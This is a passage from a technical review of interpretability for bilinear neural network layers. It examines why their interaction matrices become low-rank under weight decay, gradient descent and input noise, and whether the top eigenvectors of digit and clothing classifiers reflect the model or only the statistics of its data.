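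A nuclear-norm penalty sets small eigenvalues exactly to zero. Suppose that without a penalty the best-fitting matrix has eigenvalues of 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that the loss is half the sum of squared differences from that matrix. Each eigenvalue can then be treated separately. If its best-fitting value is m, moving it slightly from zero toward m lowers the loss by |m| per unit and raises the penalty by τ per unit, so it stays at zero unless |m| is greater than τ. Eigenvalues above that threshold shrink in magnitude by τ. With τ = 0.6, the eigenvalues become 3.4, 1.4, 0 and 0. The exact rank falls from 4 to 2, and the effective rank falls from about 2.3 to 1.7.

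This can produce a low-rank spectrum even if the task has no sharp cutoff. Suppose the best-fitting eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/512. Their effective rank is about 28. A threshold of 0.1 leaves only nine above zero, with an effective rank of about 3.5. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) study quadratic networks trained with weight decay on targets whose eigenvalues follow a power law, as these do. They find that the learned spectrum reflects a trade-off between the target, the noise in the training labels and the decay strength. Part of their analysis applies equations outside their proven range, though the results closely match their simulations.

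Erba and colleagues give an exact formula for the learned spectrum when both the width and the number of training examples are large. The learned eigenvalues are the eigenvalues of the sum of the target matrix and a random symmetric matrix, after a soft threshold like the one above. The random matrix, whose eigenvalues follow the semicircle law, represents the error from limited data and noisy labels. Weight decay therefore removes the tail of eigenvalues produced by this error, along with any real structure too weak to stand out from it. The spectra from 16 simulated training runs with 400 inputs agreed well with the formula.

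Weight decay could also determine the coefficients that the training data leave free. Even an extremely weak penalty selects a matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data equally well. For noiseless labels from a target with m hidden units, where m is much smaller than the number of inputs d, Erba and colleagues find that this choice recovers the target exactly from about 3md examples. With d = 300 and m = 10, that would be about 9,000 examples for a matrix with 45,150 free coefficients. With fewer than about md/2 examples, the network learns nothing useful about the target.

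These results require Gaussian inputs, a squared-error loss and a single hidden layer. The digit classifiers are trained on images with a loss based on class probabilities, so the theorems don't apply to them directly. The equivalence between the L2 penalty and the nuclear norm holds for any inputs and loss, provided the output weights are fixed.

### Output weights that are trained and shared

In a real bilinear layer, training changes the output weights and weight decay shrinks them too. For a layer with one output, let a hidden unit have output weight p and strength s = |p||w||v|. A unit of a given strength costs least when |p|, |w| and |v| are equal, which makes each of them s^(1/3). The minimum of p² + |w|² + |v|² is therefore

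3s^(2/3).

This favours a few strong units over many weak ones. One unit of strength 8 has a penalty of 12, while eight units of strength 1 have a total penalty of 24. With fixed output weights, the penalty would be 8 in both cases. Each hidden unit's matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so a layer with few active units has a low-rank interaction matrix.

The penalty's slope also becomes infinite as s approaches zero, so a sufficiently weak unit always adds more to the penalty than it takes off the prediction loss. But the total loss may now have several local minima, and the one training reaches can depend on the starting weights. The nuclear-norm problem doesn't have this difficulty as long as the prediction loss is convex in Q, as squared error is.

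When several outputs share a hidden unit, p becomes a list of output weights, and the decay acts on the layer's whole bilinear tensor. A unit that contributes with strength 1 to each of ten outputs has an overall strength of √10 and adds about 6.5 to the penalty. Ten separate units of strength 1 would add 30, so the penalty strongly favors sharing.

Sharing hidden units between outputs weakens the prediction that each output's spectrum is low-rank. Suppose the output for the digit 3 already uses a hidden unit that would also slightly improve the output for the digit 8. Connecting the unit to the 8 adds the square of one output weight to the weight-decay penalty, which is negligible when the weight is small. The output for the 8 will therefore usually use the unit a little, and its interaction matrix gains small eigenvalues that a separate nuclear-norm penalty might have removed. Weight decay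 on a layer with many outputs limits the number of hidden units more directly than the rank of each output's matrix.

### Weight decay in the trained models

Pearce and colleagues varied the weight decay of their digit classifiers and found that stronger decay lowered the effective rank but had little effect on the eigenvectors. They recommend weight decay as a way to remove the long tail of unimportant eigenvalues, which leaves less for a person to inspect. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations because they changed the suspected cause and measured the effect on the spectrum, though only in small image models.

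In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues report that weight decay also reduced accuracy, while adding noise to the input of each layer raised it from 98.05% to 98.34%. Using both left accuracy unchanged. A soft threshold would produce the loss seen with weight decay, since it shrinks the large eigenvalues as well as removing the small ones.

These models were all trained with AdamW, whose weight decay is not exactly an L2 penalty. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, then shrinks the weight in a separate step. Once a weight settles, this acts like an L2 penalty whose strength depends on the size of that weight's past gradients. The derivation of the nuclear norm needs the same penalty on every entry of w and v, so it holds only approximately for these models.

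Weight decay may also have too little time to act. In the longer paper, the digit classifiers use a decay setting of 1.0, a learning rate that starts at 0.001 and falls along a cosine curve, and about 30 training steps per epoch (one pass through the data). With these settings, a weight that received no gradient would keep about 74% of its initial size after 20 epochs and 22% after 100, the shortest and longest runs that Pearce and colleagues list. A hidden unit's strength is a product of three such sizes, so it would fall to about 41% or 1%. Decay alone therefore could not remove the random starting weights in a short run. The two larger language models trained for much longer with a decay setting of 0.1, and by the same calculation an unused weight would keep about 3% of its initial size.

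### Gradient descent from small weights

Even without weight decay, gradient descent can be biased toward low-rank solutions. Researchers have studied this mostly in matrix factorisation, where they write an unknown matrix X as UUᵀ and train U instead of X. A quadratic network whose output weights are all 1 uses the same parameterisation, since its output is the sum of its squared hidden units, xᵀUUᵀx.

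The mechanism is easiest to see for one eigenvalue. Let the target value be m and the current value be q = a², where a is the weight being trained. With a loss of ½(q − m)² and very small steps, q changes at a rate of

4q(m − q).

While q is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 4m, so large eigenvalues emerge much earlier than small ones. For targets of 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.3, starting from one millionth, the eigenvalues reach half their final size at times of about 0.95, 1.8, 6.6 and 10.5. If training stops at time 4, the spectrum is roughly 4, 2, 0.003 and 0.0001. All four would reach their targets with more training, so the low rank in this example comes from stopping early.

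Trainable output weights increase the delay, because each eigenvalue is then a product of three weights that all have to grow from near zero. If all the weights start at the same small size, the weights that produce an eigenvalue of 2 have only doubled by the time an eigenvalue of 4 emerges.

When many matrices fit the data perfectly, gradient descent may favour one of low rank. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tried to recover a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 linear measurements. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 free entries, so many matrices fit the measurements perfectly. They wrote the matrix as X = UUᵀ, with U large enough for X to have full rank. Gradient descent on U still found a good reconstruction when it started close to zero and took small steps, while gradient descent on X itself did much worse. They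 conjectured that, as the starting weights and step size approach zero, gradient descent on U converges to the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the measurements.

They proved this only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result. An input x to a bilinear layer corresponds to the measurement matrix xxᵀ, and two such matrices commute only if their inputs are parallel or perpendicular, which real images and activations usually aren't.

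Li, Ma and Zhang (2017) proved a stronger result in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*. They showed that gradient descent from small weights approximately recovers a low-rank matrix when the measurements nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, a condition called the restricted isometry property. Throughout training, the learned matrix stays close to one whose rank is no higher than the target's. The remaining error depends on the size of the starting weights, and the guarantee holds for a long but limited stretch of training.

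Their extension to quadratic networks assumes Gaussian inputs, output weights fixed at 1 and labels from a network with r hidden units. Measurements of the form xxᵀ don't satisfy the restricted isometry property, so Li and colleagues had to modify gradient descent. The number of examples the theorem requires grows with d and r⁵. If it were dr⁵, without the other factors, d = 300 and r = 10 would require 30 million examples, 500 times as many as MNIST has. Li and colleagues think the dependence on r is probably looser than necessary.

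Later work questions whether the nuclear norm correctly describes the bias towards low rank, but not the bias itself. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) reports that, in experiments, matrix factorisation consistently recovered matrices better than nuclear-norm minimisation did, and suggests that there may be no simple norm that describes the bias of gradient descent. According to a review of earlier results in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024), training under certain assumptions is equivalent to a greedy procedure that increases the rank as needed. *Bilinear Sequence Regression* (2024), which studies a related model for sequences of vectors, found that gradient descent from small weights could recover the target with less data than nuclear-norm minimisation needed. The solution with the smallest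 nuclear norm wasn't a stable stopping point for gradient descent.

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) describes a setting in which training converges to a matrix whose rank equals the number of positive eigenvalues of a fixed matrix. The negative eigenvalues are lost because a sum of squares cannot represent them. A bilinear layer can represent them, so it would not become low-rank for this reason. The analysis does confirm that eigenvalues near zero slow training. If there are many of them, the time to converge grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

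Two details of how Pearce and colleagues trained their models make it less likely that any of this applies to them. The first is the size of the starting weights. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) emphasises that small starting weights are particularly important for reaching low-rank solutions, and that large ones can lead to lazy training, in which the weights barely move. Pearce and colleagues started their language models with the standard GPT-2 settings, which give each weight a standard deviation of 0.02. At width 512, a weight vector then has a length of about 0.45, which is not close to zero. Their published tests vary weight decay, noise and data augmentation, but not the size of the starting weights.

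The other detail is the optimiser, AdamW. In the example above, large eigenvalues emerge first because their weights have larger gradients. AdamW rescales gradients, so early in training all weights move at about the same speed. If each of the four eigenvalues (4, 2, 0.5 and 0.3) depended on a single weight, the weights would grow together until each reached the square root of its eigenvalue, so the smallest eigenvalue would finish first. In a real layer each eigenvector depends on many weights, so the effect should be less extreme, but the theorems about gradient descent don't cover AdamW. For these models, an implicit preference for low rank is a reasonable conjecture that nobody has tested directly.

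### Input noise

Pearce and colleagues also trained digit classifiers with random noise added to the images, but they contradict themselves about how the noise affects rank. In the main text of the longer paper, they write that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum and cite an appendix for support. In that appendix, they measure the effective rank and report that noise increases the number of important eigenvalues, while weight decay reduces it. The appendix is more credible because it contains the measurements. The mistake may have arisen because they also apply the effective-rank formula there to the pixels of the top eigenvectors, which noise makes sparser.

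A short calculation helps to explain why noise need not lower the rank. Let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate of the layer's input. The output becomes

(x + ε)ᵀQ(x + ε) = xᵀQx + 2εᵀQx + εᵀQε.

The second term is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, with variance 4s²|Qx|². In the coordinates of the eigenvectors, the third term is Σᵢλᵢεᵢ². Each εᵢ² has variance 2s⁴, so this term has variance 2s⁴Σᵢλᵢ². The two terms are uncorrelated because their product contains only odd powers of the noise, which average to zero. The noise therefore adds a variance of

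4s²|Qx|² + 2s⁴‖Q‖²,

where ‖Q‖ is the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared entries of Q and also the sum of its squared eigenvalues. (For noise added to the pixels, as in the longer paper, the formula applies to the matrix EᵀQE in pixel coordinates.) Under a squared-error loss, this variance adds directly to the expected loss, so the noise acts as a penalty. It also shifts the average output by s² times the sum of the eigenvalues.

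Since |Qx|² equals Σᵢλᵢ²(vᵢ·x)², both parts of the penalty depend on squared eigenvalues. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so it doesn't remove a small eigenvalue that improves the fit even slightly. For example, adding 0.3 times the sum of squared eigenvalues to the earlier loss turns eigenvalues of 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.3 into 2.5, 1.25, 0.31 and 0.19. All four shrink by the same factor, so none becomes zero and the effective rank stays at 2.3.

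A squared penalty can even favour a higher rank. One eigenvalue of 4 has a penalty of 16, whereas four eigenvalues of 1 have the same total size but a penalty of 4. The sum of squares is the denominator of the effective rank, so reducing it tends to raise the effective rank. This agrees with the measurements in the appendix. The penalty could instead lower the effective rank if most of the small eigenvalues belong to directions in which the images hardly vary. Those eigenvalues contribute little to the fit, so noise shrinks them more than the rest, though still not to zero.

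### The choice of output direction

Each output direction has its own interaction matrix, so two directions in the same layer can have very different spectra. Suppose one output has the matrix aaᵀ and another has bbᵀ, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. Each matrix has rank 1, but an output direction that combines the two equally has a matrix proportional to aaᵀ + bbᵀ, which has two equal nonzero eigenvalues. A direction that mixes fifty such outputs could have an effective rank of 50.

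The task doesn't completely determine a digit classifier's logits, although they seem a natural choice of outputs to decompose. The model's probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding the same matrix to all ten digits' interaction matrices would change every logit by the same amount on a given image, so the predictions would stay the same, but all ten spectra could change. In the toy task with two answers, Pearce and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by decomposing the difference between the two logits. For the digits they decomposed each logit separately, so the low rank of those matrices depends partly on which of these equivalent solutions training produced. Weight decay is a likely influence, since it discourages adding anything that doesn't help.

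For language models, the output directions come from an SAE, and the SAE's training makes a large difference. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs, each for twice as long as the one before. They measured the correlations for two eigenvectors, excluding features that were active fewer than ten times in the sample. They also measured each SAE's reconstruction error and the loss recovered, which indicates how much of the language model's performance is kept when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's real output.

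| Relative training time | Mean correlation with two eigenvectors | Loss recovered | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The mean correlation more than tripled while the usual measures of SAE quality barely changed. In the SAEs with less training, the features fell into two groups, one with low correlations and one with high. Longer training moved features towards the high group. A feature's correlation had little to do with how often it was active. Pearce and colleagues interpret this shift as a hidden transition as the SAE approaches convergence.

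One possible reason is that the early directions mix several of the layer's computations, and further training separates them. Each direction would then need fewer eigenvectors, as in the example with a and b. But the experiment measured correlations on active inputs, which can be high even when a spectrum is not low-rank. Longer training may instead have made each feature active on a more uniform set of inputs.

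Computing the effective rank of every feature in all five SAEs would distinguish between these possibilities, and it requires only the weights. Random output directions in the same layer would provide a baseline. If their spectra were as low-rank as those of the SAE features, the layer itself would be the cause. If their spectra were much closer to that of a random matrix, the low rank would depend on choosing directions that match what the layer computes.

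## Why the top eigenvectors look interpretable

When an image classifier has a low-rank spectrum, each class has only a few eigenvectors worth inspecting, and many of them resemble strokes, edges or whole digits. One reason to expect this is that a top eigenvector is, by construction, the input pattern to which the output responds most strongly, and in a classifier that pattern should look like something that distinguishes the class. Another is that, under simple assumptions, the eigenvectors depend only on the training data, so many different models that fit the data well would produce similar eigenvectors.

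### The input that moves the output most

For any input x of length 1, the squares (vᵢ·x)² add up to 1, so the output Σᵢλᵢ(vᵢ·x)² is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, and reaches either limit when x points along the matching eigenvector. The top eigenvector is therefore the input of length 1 that moves the output furthest from zero, up or down depending on the sign of its eigenvalue. The next eigenvector does the same among inputs at right angles to the first, and so on. In the two-dimensional hidden unit from earlier, the output is 0.6 when the input is either weight vector and 0.8 when it is the top eigenvector, which lies halfway between them.

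The eigendecomposition of a bilinear layer finds the input of a given norm that most strongly activates an output, directly from the weights. In an ordinary network, researchers have to search for that input step by step, and the search can stop at one that is only better than similar inputs.

In the digit classifiers, the eigenvectors belong to the layer's input space and not to pixel space, so Pearce and colleagues draw an eigenvector v by mapping it back through the embedding E, which gives the pixel pattern Eᵀv. Since v·(Ex) equals (Eᵀv)·x, this pattern is an exact template for an image x. Squaring its dot product with x and multiplying by the eigenvalue gives the amount the eigenvector adds to the logit. The pixel pattern of length 1 that gives the highest logit is an eigenvector of EᵀQE, and Eᵀv need not point in the same direction. Eᵀv usually isn't a possible image either, because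 it has negative values and pixel brightness can't be negative.

### What class statistics alone would produce

A short calculation shows how much of an eigenvector's appearance could come from the data. Suppose the inputs x are Gaussian with mean zero and identity covariance. Let y be 1 for members of a class and 0 for everything else, and let p be the frequency of the class. The task is to predict y as the sum of a constant, a linear term and a quadratic term xᵀQx, chosen to minimize the mean squared error.

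For such inputs, the products xᵢxⱼ and the squares xᵢ² are uncorrelated with one another and with the linear terms. Each coefficient is therefore the term's covariance with y divided by the term's own variance. That variance is 1 for a product of two different inputs and 2 for a square, a pattern that Belrose and Rigg also use to simplify their quadratic fits. The coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is pE[xᵢxⱼ | class], which a symmetric Q splits equally between two entries. The coefficient of xᵢ² is ½p(E[xᵢ² | class] − 1). Together they give

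Q = ½p(E[xxᵀ | class] − I).

Subtracting the identity matrix lowers every eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ | class] by 1 and leaves its eigenvectors unchanged. The eigenvectors of Q are therefore the principal axes of the class, the directions that best summarise how its members spread out from the average of all the data. If the class has a mean square of s² along one of these axes, the eigenvalue is ½p(s² − 1), which is positive when the class extends further along that axis than the data as a whole and negative when it extends less. For a digit that makes up a tenth of the data, a mean square of 5 gives an eigenvalue of 0.2, and a mean square of 0.2 gives −0.04.

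Statisticians use the same matrix to find which directions in a dataset matter. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes the method, called principal Hessian directions. For Gaussian inputs, E[y(xxᵀ − I)], which is twice Q, equals the average Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the function that relates y to x. If class membership depends on only a few directions, every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue lies in the space those directions span.

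The formula predicts pictures much like the published ones. If a class differs from the rest of the data mainly in its average, then E[xxᵀ | class] − I is close to mmᵀ, where m is that average, and the top eigenvector looks like a typical member of the class. If some people write a stroke higher than others do, one principal axis will be positive at one position of the stroke and negative at the other, producing a striped pattern. A region where other digits often have ink and this digit never does gives a negative eigenvalue, because the class varies less there than the data as a whole.

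The bilinear layers in the digit classifiers have no constant term. Leaving this term out of the calculation shifts all the eigenvalues equally but doesn't change the eigenvectors. A more important difference is that the classifiers minimise a loss based on class probabilities, so the formula can only be a rough guide to what they learn.

### Where real pixels depart from the formula

Real pixels don't satisfy the assumptions. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, pixels near the border are almost always black, and the values are far from Gaussian.

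If the inputs are Gaussian but are correlated or have unequal variances, a correction is enough. *Sensitivity of principal Hessian direction analysis* (2007) gives the average matrix of second derivatives as Σ⁻¹Σ_yxxΣ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_yxx measures how products of inputs vary with y. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ on both sides greatly enlarges the weights of pixels that hardly vary. For example, if two uncorrelated pixels have variances of 1 and 0.01, and the mean square of each is twice as large within the class as overall, their entries in Q are ½p and 50p. The second pixel has a hundred times the weight but a hundredth of the variance, so on average both add the same amount to the output. In a picture of the weights, however, only the second would be visible. Correlation has a similar effect, because if two neighbouring pixels are nearly always equal, their difference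 hardly varies, and the fit can give it a large weight that makes the picture look grainy.

No such correction exists for inputs that are far from Gaussian, a problem neuroscientists know well. To find out what a neuron responds to, they show an animal random stimuli, collect those that precede a spike, and look for directions in which the variance of this subset differs from that of all the stimuli. This is the class-statistics calculation with "caused a spike" as the class, except that it first subtracts the subset's average. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, explain that the standard method is guaranteed to find the right directions only when the stimuli are Gaussian. In their example, the stimuli lie on a ring and the neuron's response depends only on the horizontal coordinate. If each coordinate has a mean square of 1 overall, the two mean squares must sum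 to 2 for any subset of the ring, so stimuli that cause spikes and have a horizontal mean square of 1.6 must have a vertical mean square of 0.4. The vertical direction then looks relevant although it does not affect the neuron. Samengo and Gollisch extend the method to any distribution that is spherical or a stretched version of a sphere, but the distribution of digit images is neither.

A recognisable eigenvector may therefore reveal as much about the images as about how the model processes them. Other interpretability methods have the same problem. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) examines saliency maps, which mark the pixels behind a classifier's decision, and finds that some look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. It concludes that "visual inspection is insufficient" to tell the two apart. Similarly, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not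 Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) argues that interpretability scores for SAE features can reflect simple statistics of the data, so it recommends testing the same method on a model with random weights.

Eigenvectors should pass that test easily, because they come from the weights alone and an untrained bilinear layer would produce pictures of noise. A picture of a 3 therefore shows that training put something about 3s into the weights. A harder test is to compare the eigenvectors with the principal axes of the class, which anyone can compute from labelled images without training a model. If a trained model's eigenvectors differed from these axes, the differences would show what the model adds. Neither paper by Pearce and colleagues reports this comparison.

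### Strokes, edges and stray pixels

In the digit classifiers, the top positive eigenvector of each class either emphasises a curve specific to the digit or resembles a typical example of it. For the digit 5, Pearce and colleagues find that the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but they generally mark features of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke. An image that matches the first negative eigenvector of the digit 4 is most likely a 9. One would expect all of this from the class-statistics formula.

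For clothing, the top eigenvectors detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between the legs of trousers. Such an eigenvector is positive on one side of the edge and negative on the other. Its dot product with the image therefore cancels out when the area is uniformly bright, and has a large square when only one side is bright.

The choice of which eigenvectors to show also affects how interpretable they look. The workshop paper orders them by average contribution, which Pearce and colleagues point out favours more complete images because those overlap more with the inputs. The eigenvectors for 0, 2, 3 and 6 looked like whole digits, and those for 4 and 5 looked like parts of digits.

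Without noise during training, the eigenvectors look much less tidy when plotted as images, with large weights on pixels near the border that are rarely lit. Pearce and colleagues interpret these weights as overfitting to unusual images, and show that adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel removes them. As the noise increases, the eigenvectors look more like digits. The strongest noise they show has a norm of 1 by their measure, compared with about 0.3 for an average digit, and it heavily distorts the digits but leaves them recognisable.

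The two-pixel example suggests why adding noise works. Noise with a variance of 1 raises the pixel variances from 1 and 0.01 to 2 and 1.01, and leaves Σ_yxx unchanged because the noise doesn't depend on the class. The two entries in Q fall from ½p and 50p to 0.125p and about 0.005p, so the pixel that varies more now has the larger entry. With even more noise, the inputs become nearly Gaussian with nearly equal variance in all directions, which is what the simple formula assumes. Noise may therefore make the eigenvectors look more like digits by bringing them closer to the plain statistics of the class. This would also explain why Perlin noise, which changes brightness in smooth patches, worked worst of the types tested and didn't fix the overfitting. Smooth patches add little variance to the difference between neighbouring pixels, so the fit can still give that difference a large weight.

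Other common ways to reduce overfitting had less effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made no visible difference even at rates above 0.5, and blurring, rotating or shifting the images only made the stray patches smoother or broader. In the workshop paper, a combination of noise and weight decay made the eigenvectors far cleaner without changing accuracy, so a model's accuracy doesn't determine how readable its eigenvectors are. Noisy eigenvector images can also reveal overfitting that a test score might hide.

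### Agreement between training runs

If the eigenvectors depended on the random starting weights, there would be little point in interpreting them. Pearce and colleagues trained five models of each size and found that the top eigenvectors from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, with higher values for larger models. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels would typically have a similarity of about 0.04.

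The workshop paper used a more lenient measure, matching each positive eigenvector of a model of width 300 with the most similar one in another model. For roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit, the best match had a similarity of around 0.9 in another model of width 300 and between 0.5 and 0.6 in a model of width 30, though the width-30 matches could still look alike.

This rules out the top eigenvectors being accidents of a single run. It doesn't show whether they reflect the model's mechanism or the data, because every run uses the same images and therefore the same class statistics. The comparison with random directions is also a weak test, since any two smooth patterns in the middle of the image overlap somewhat. The similarity between eigenvectors for different digits would be a stricter baseline.

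Changing the mechanism is more informative than changing the starting weights. Abohwo and Mosen put a mild nonlinearity back into the gate. They report that similarity to the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer is 0.95 for the most important ones and never falls below 0.5. This suggests that the pictures depend more on the data and the task than on the exact form of the layer. But their gate is nearly linear for small inputs, so the two mechanisms are not very different.

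Individual directions may not agree either. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), which decomposes language model activations into quadratic functions, reports that the recovered input subspace is stable even though the individual components disagree. A stable subspace alone would not justify interpreting its directions one by one.

### A task with a known answer

The target-image task allows a direct check because the researchers know the rule that the model should learn. The task comes from Stephen Casper's 2023 public challenge to work out how a trained classifier assigned its labels. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it with a combination of methods, but they needed the original dataset and a hint about what to look for. Pearce and colleagues couldn't apply the eigendecomposition to the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task.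 The bilinear network had a single large eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector matched the target image, which is enough to recover the rule without any data.

The bias supplies the threshold this task needs by subtracting a constant from λ(v·x)², so the layer outputs "true" when the result is positive. In the model trained by Pearce and colleagues, the learned bias did contribute negatively. Without a bias, the layer can only compare squares with other squares, for example the similarity with the total brightness of the image. Pearce and colleagues report that models without a bias relied on such regularities in the data and generalised poorly.

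This is the strongest evidence that an eigenvector can correspond to what a model computes, but the task suits the method unusually well. Apart from the threshold, the rule is close to the square of a single dot product, which is the form of one eigenvector's contribution. A rule that combined several overlapping patterns would be a harder test. Pearce and colleagues, unlike the participants in the challenge, also knew the answer in advance.

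### Masks built from the weights

To test whether the eigenvectors influence a classifier's decisions, Pearce and colleagues used them to build adversarial masks, patterns that cause the model to misclassify any image they are added to. Eigenvectors for different digits are not orthogonal, so adding a top eigenvector of the digit 3 to make the model classify every image as a 3 would also activate the eigenvectors of other digits.

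Adding one eigenvector to an image can also change the image's dot product with other eigenvectors. Suppose the digit 3 has the eigenvector (1, 0) and the digit 8 has (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to an image changes its dot product with the first eigenvector by 1 and with the second by 0.6. The pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse, avoids this by providing one mask per eigenvector. Each mask has a dot product of 1 with its own eigenvector and 0 with all the others. The mask for the digit 3 is (1, −0.75), and adding it to an image changes the first dot product by 1 and the second by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

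Pearce and colleagues built masks in this way from the top ten positive eigenvectors, without training anything or running the model. On average, the masks for the top three eigenvectors reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and caused more images to be misclassified as the intended digit. The masks worked even on a model trained with noise, which should make it harder to fool. On a model trained without noise, a mask restricted to border pixels that are active in less than 1% of images also worked, which confirms that the stray weights in the pictures affect the model's decisions.

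The experiment shows that these directions affect the model's answers. This had to be true to some extent, because the logits are sums of the eigenvectors' contributions, and a large enough change to a large term will change the answer. Shuffled masks are also a weak comparison because they don't resemble anything in the data. A mask made from the average 3 would be a better comparison, as it doesn't require access to the model either.

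One eigenvector for the digit 3 looks like a 3, but the mask built from it raises the eigenvector's contribution without looking like a 3. An eigenvector responds to any input that has a large enough dot product with it, so one that looks like a 3 can also respond to inputs that don't.

### Quadratic fits to ordinary networks

Belrose and Rigg are concerned that nobody knows how much of what SAEs learn is about the model and how much is about its data, so their quadratic approximations assume as little as possible about the inputs. They trained a ReLU MLP with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, saved it at many points during training, and fitted linear and quadratic functions to each saved version.

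Images of 784 pixels have 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, so the exact fit would require a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore first computed the fit for independent Gaussian inputs, where this matrix is diagonal, and then refined it on samples that imitate the digits. The first step is the class-statistics calculation with the network's output in place of the class label. Since its inputs are pure noise, any digit-like pattern in the result must come from the network's weights. The refinement reintroduces the statistics of the digits, so the final pictures don't completely separate their effect from that of the weights.

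For the digit 3, the top eigenvector of the quadratic function began as noise and gradually came to look like a 3. It was easiest to recognise between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps, after which the network began to overfit and artefacts appeared. From somewhere between 500 and 1,000 steps until around 4,000, the linear fit steadily worsened while the quadratic fit stayed about as good, which suggests the network was learning mostly quadratic structure during this period. Readable eigenvectors therefore also arise in a network whose mechanism differs from that of bilinear layers, as one would expect if they largely reflect the task and the data.

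Belrose and Rigg also tested whether their fits capture what the network relies on by removing the most important directions from every test image and measuring the network's accuracy. Removing four directions reduced accuracy to below 50%, and removing ten of the 784 reduced it to roughly chance, although people could still read the digits. This evidence is striking, but it doesn't show that the network depends on the eigenvectors of the quadratic fit, because the directions came from the linear fit.

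### Eigenfilters in a maze-solving agent

In a convolutional layer, the eigenvectors are small filters, which Oozeer and colleagues call eigenfilters. Each individual channel of their maze agent has only two, too few to show much about what the agent has learned, so they needed a more meaningful output direction. They got one by training a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's activations, to detect whether the cheese was at one particular position. They trained it on 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without.

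Probes for the cheese on the network's main pathway had F1 scores (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms) of over 99%. But probes after the first convolution, before any bilinear layer, already scored 99.88%. Probes on the direct outputs of the bilinear layers inside the network's blocks scored between 0% and 69%. The high scores therefore show that information about the cheese is available, but not that the bilinear layers compute it.

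Oozeer and colleagues then split the probe into components, each combining a direction across channels with a spatial pattern. The largest component explained 30% of the probe's variance, and it took 16 components to explain 90%. They decomposed a bilinear layer along the channel direction of the largest component and examined its top positive and top negative eigenfilters. The positive eigenfilter responded to many patterns in the maze, but most strongly to the cheese. The negative eigenfilter reduced the response to the other patterns without erasing the response to the cheese.

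The two filters detect cheese only in combination, so interpreting either alone would be misleading. The result also covers less than a third of a probe for a single position. The researchers ablated eigenfilters of individual channels and eigenvectors for actions, but not the pair that detects cheese, so the evidence for this pair consists of activation maps. They also acknowledge that the inputs that most strongly activated an eigenvector tended to be uninformative, and that they found the agent difficult to interpret without data.

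### Looking meaningful, being used and carrying one concept

An eigenvector can look meaningful even if it has little influence on the model or combines several concepts. Pictures and agreement between runs are evidence only that eigenvectors reliably look meaningful. The masks show that the model uses them, as do the truncation tests, where a few eigenvectors per digit preserve nearly all the accuracy. But both tests would give the same result if each eigenvector combined several unrelated concepts. The target-image task comes closest to showing that an eigenvector represents one concept. Even there, the eigenvector responds to both the target and its complement, which count as one concept only because the labelling rule treats them alike.

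An eigenvector's picture can be misleading, as the digit 1 shows. In the workshop paper, the three images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for 1 are all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect the top negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel this effect, so the model doesn't necessarily misclassify 4s as 1s. Still, someone who saw only the picture and the class label might have called the top positive eigenvector a detector of 1s.

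Hand-picked examples add to this risk. For digits, Pearce and colleagues show eigenvectors for all ten classes, so selection is a minor concern. For language models, where there is no picture to check, they say they cherry-picked the circuit for negated sentiment, and their eigenvectors for the word "swim" come from a preliminary investigation. Selection can also happen through the choice of settings. Abohwo and Mosen chose their gate's settings partly because these gave the most interpretable eigenvectors, so their pictures show the method's best results.

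*Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study how models train, says that distinguishing a model's computation from the structure of its data is an open problem. It proposes that an interpretation should predict the model's behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find it, particularly where the supposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts no longer work. For the digit 5, researchers could choose eigenvectors at random, write down what each appears to detect, and then edit the images. If an eigenvector detects the top stroke, erasing that stroke should remove most of the eigenvector's contribution, and changing the rest of the digit should have little effect.

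## What it takes for an eigenvector to stand for one concept

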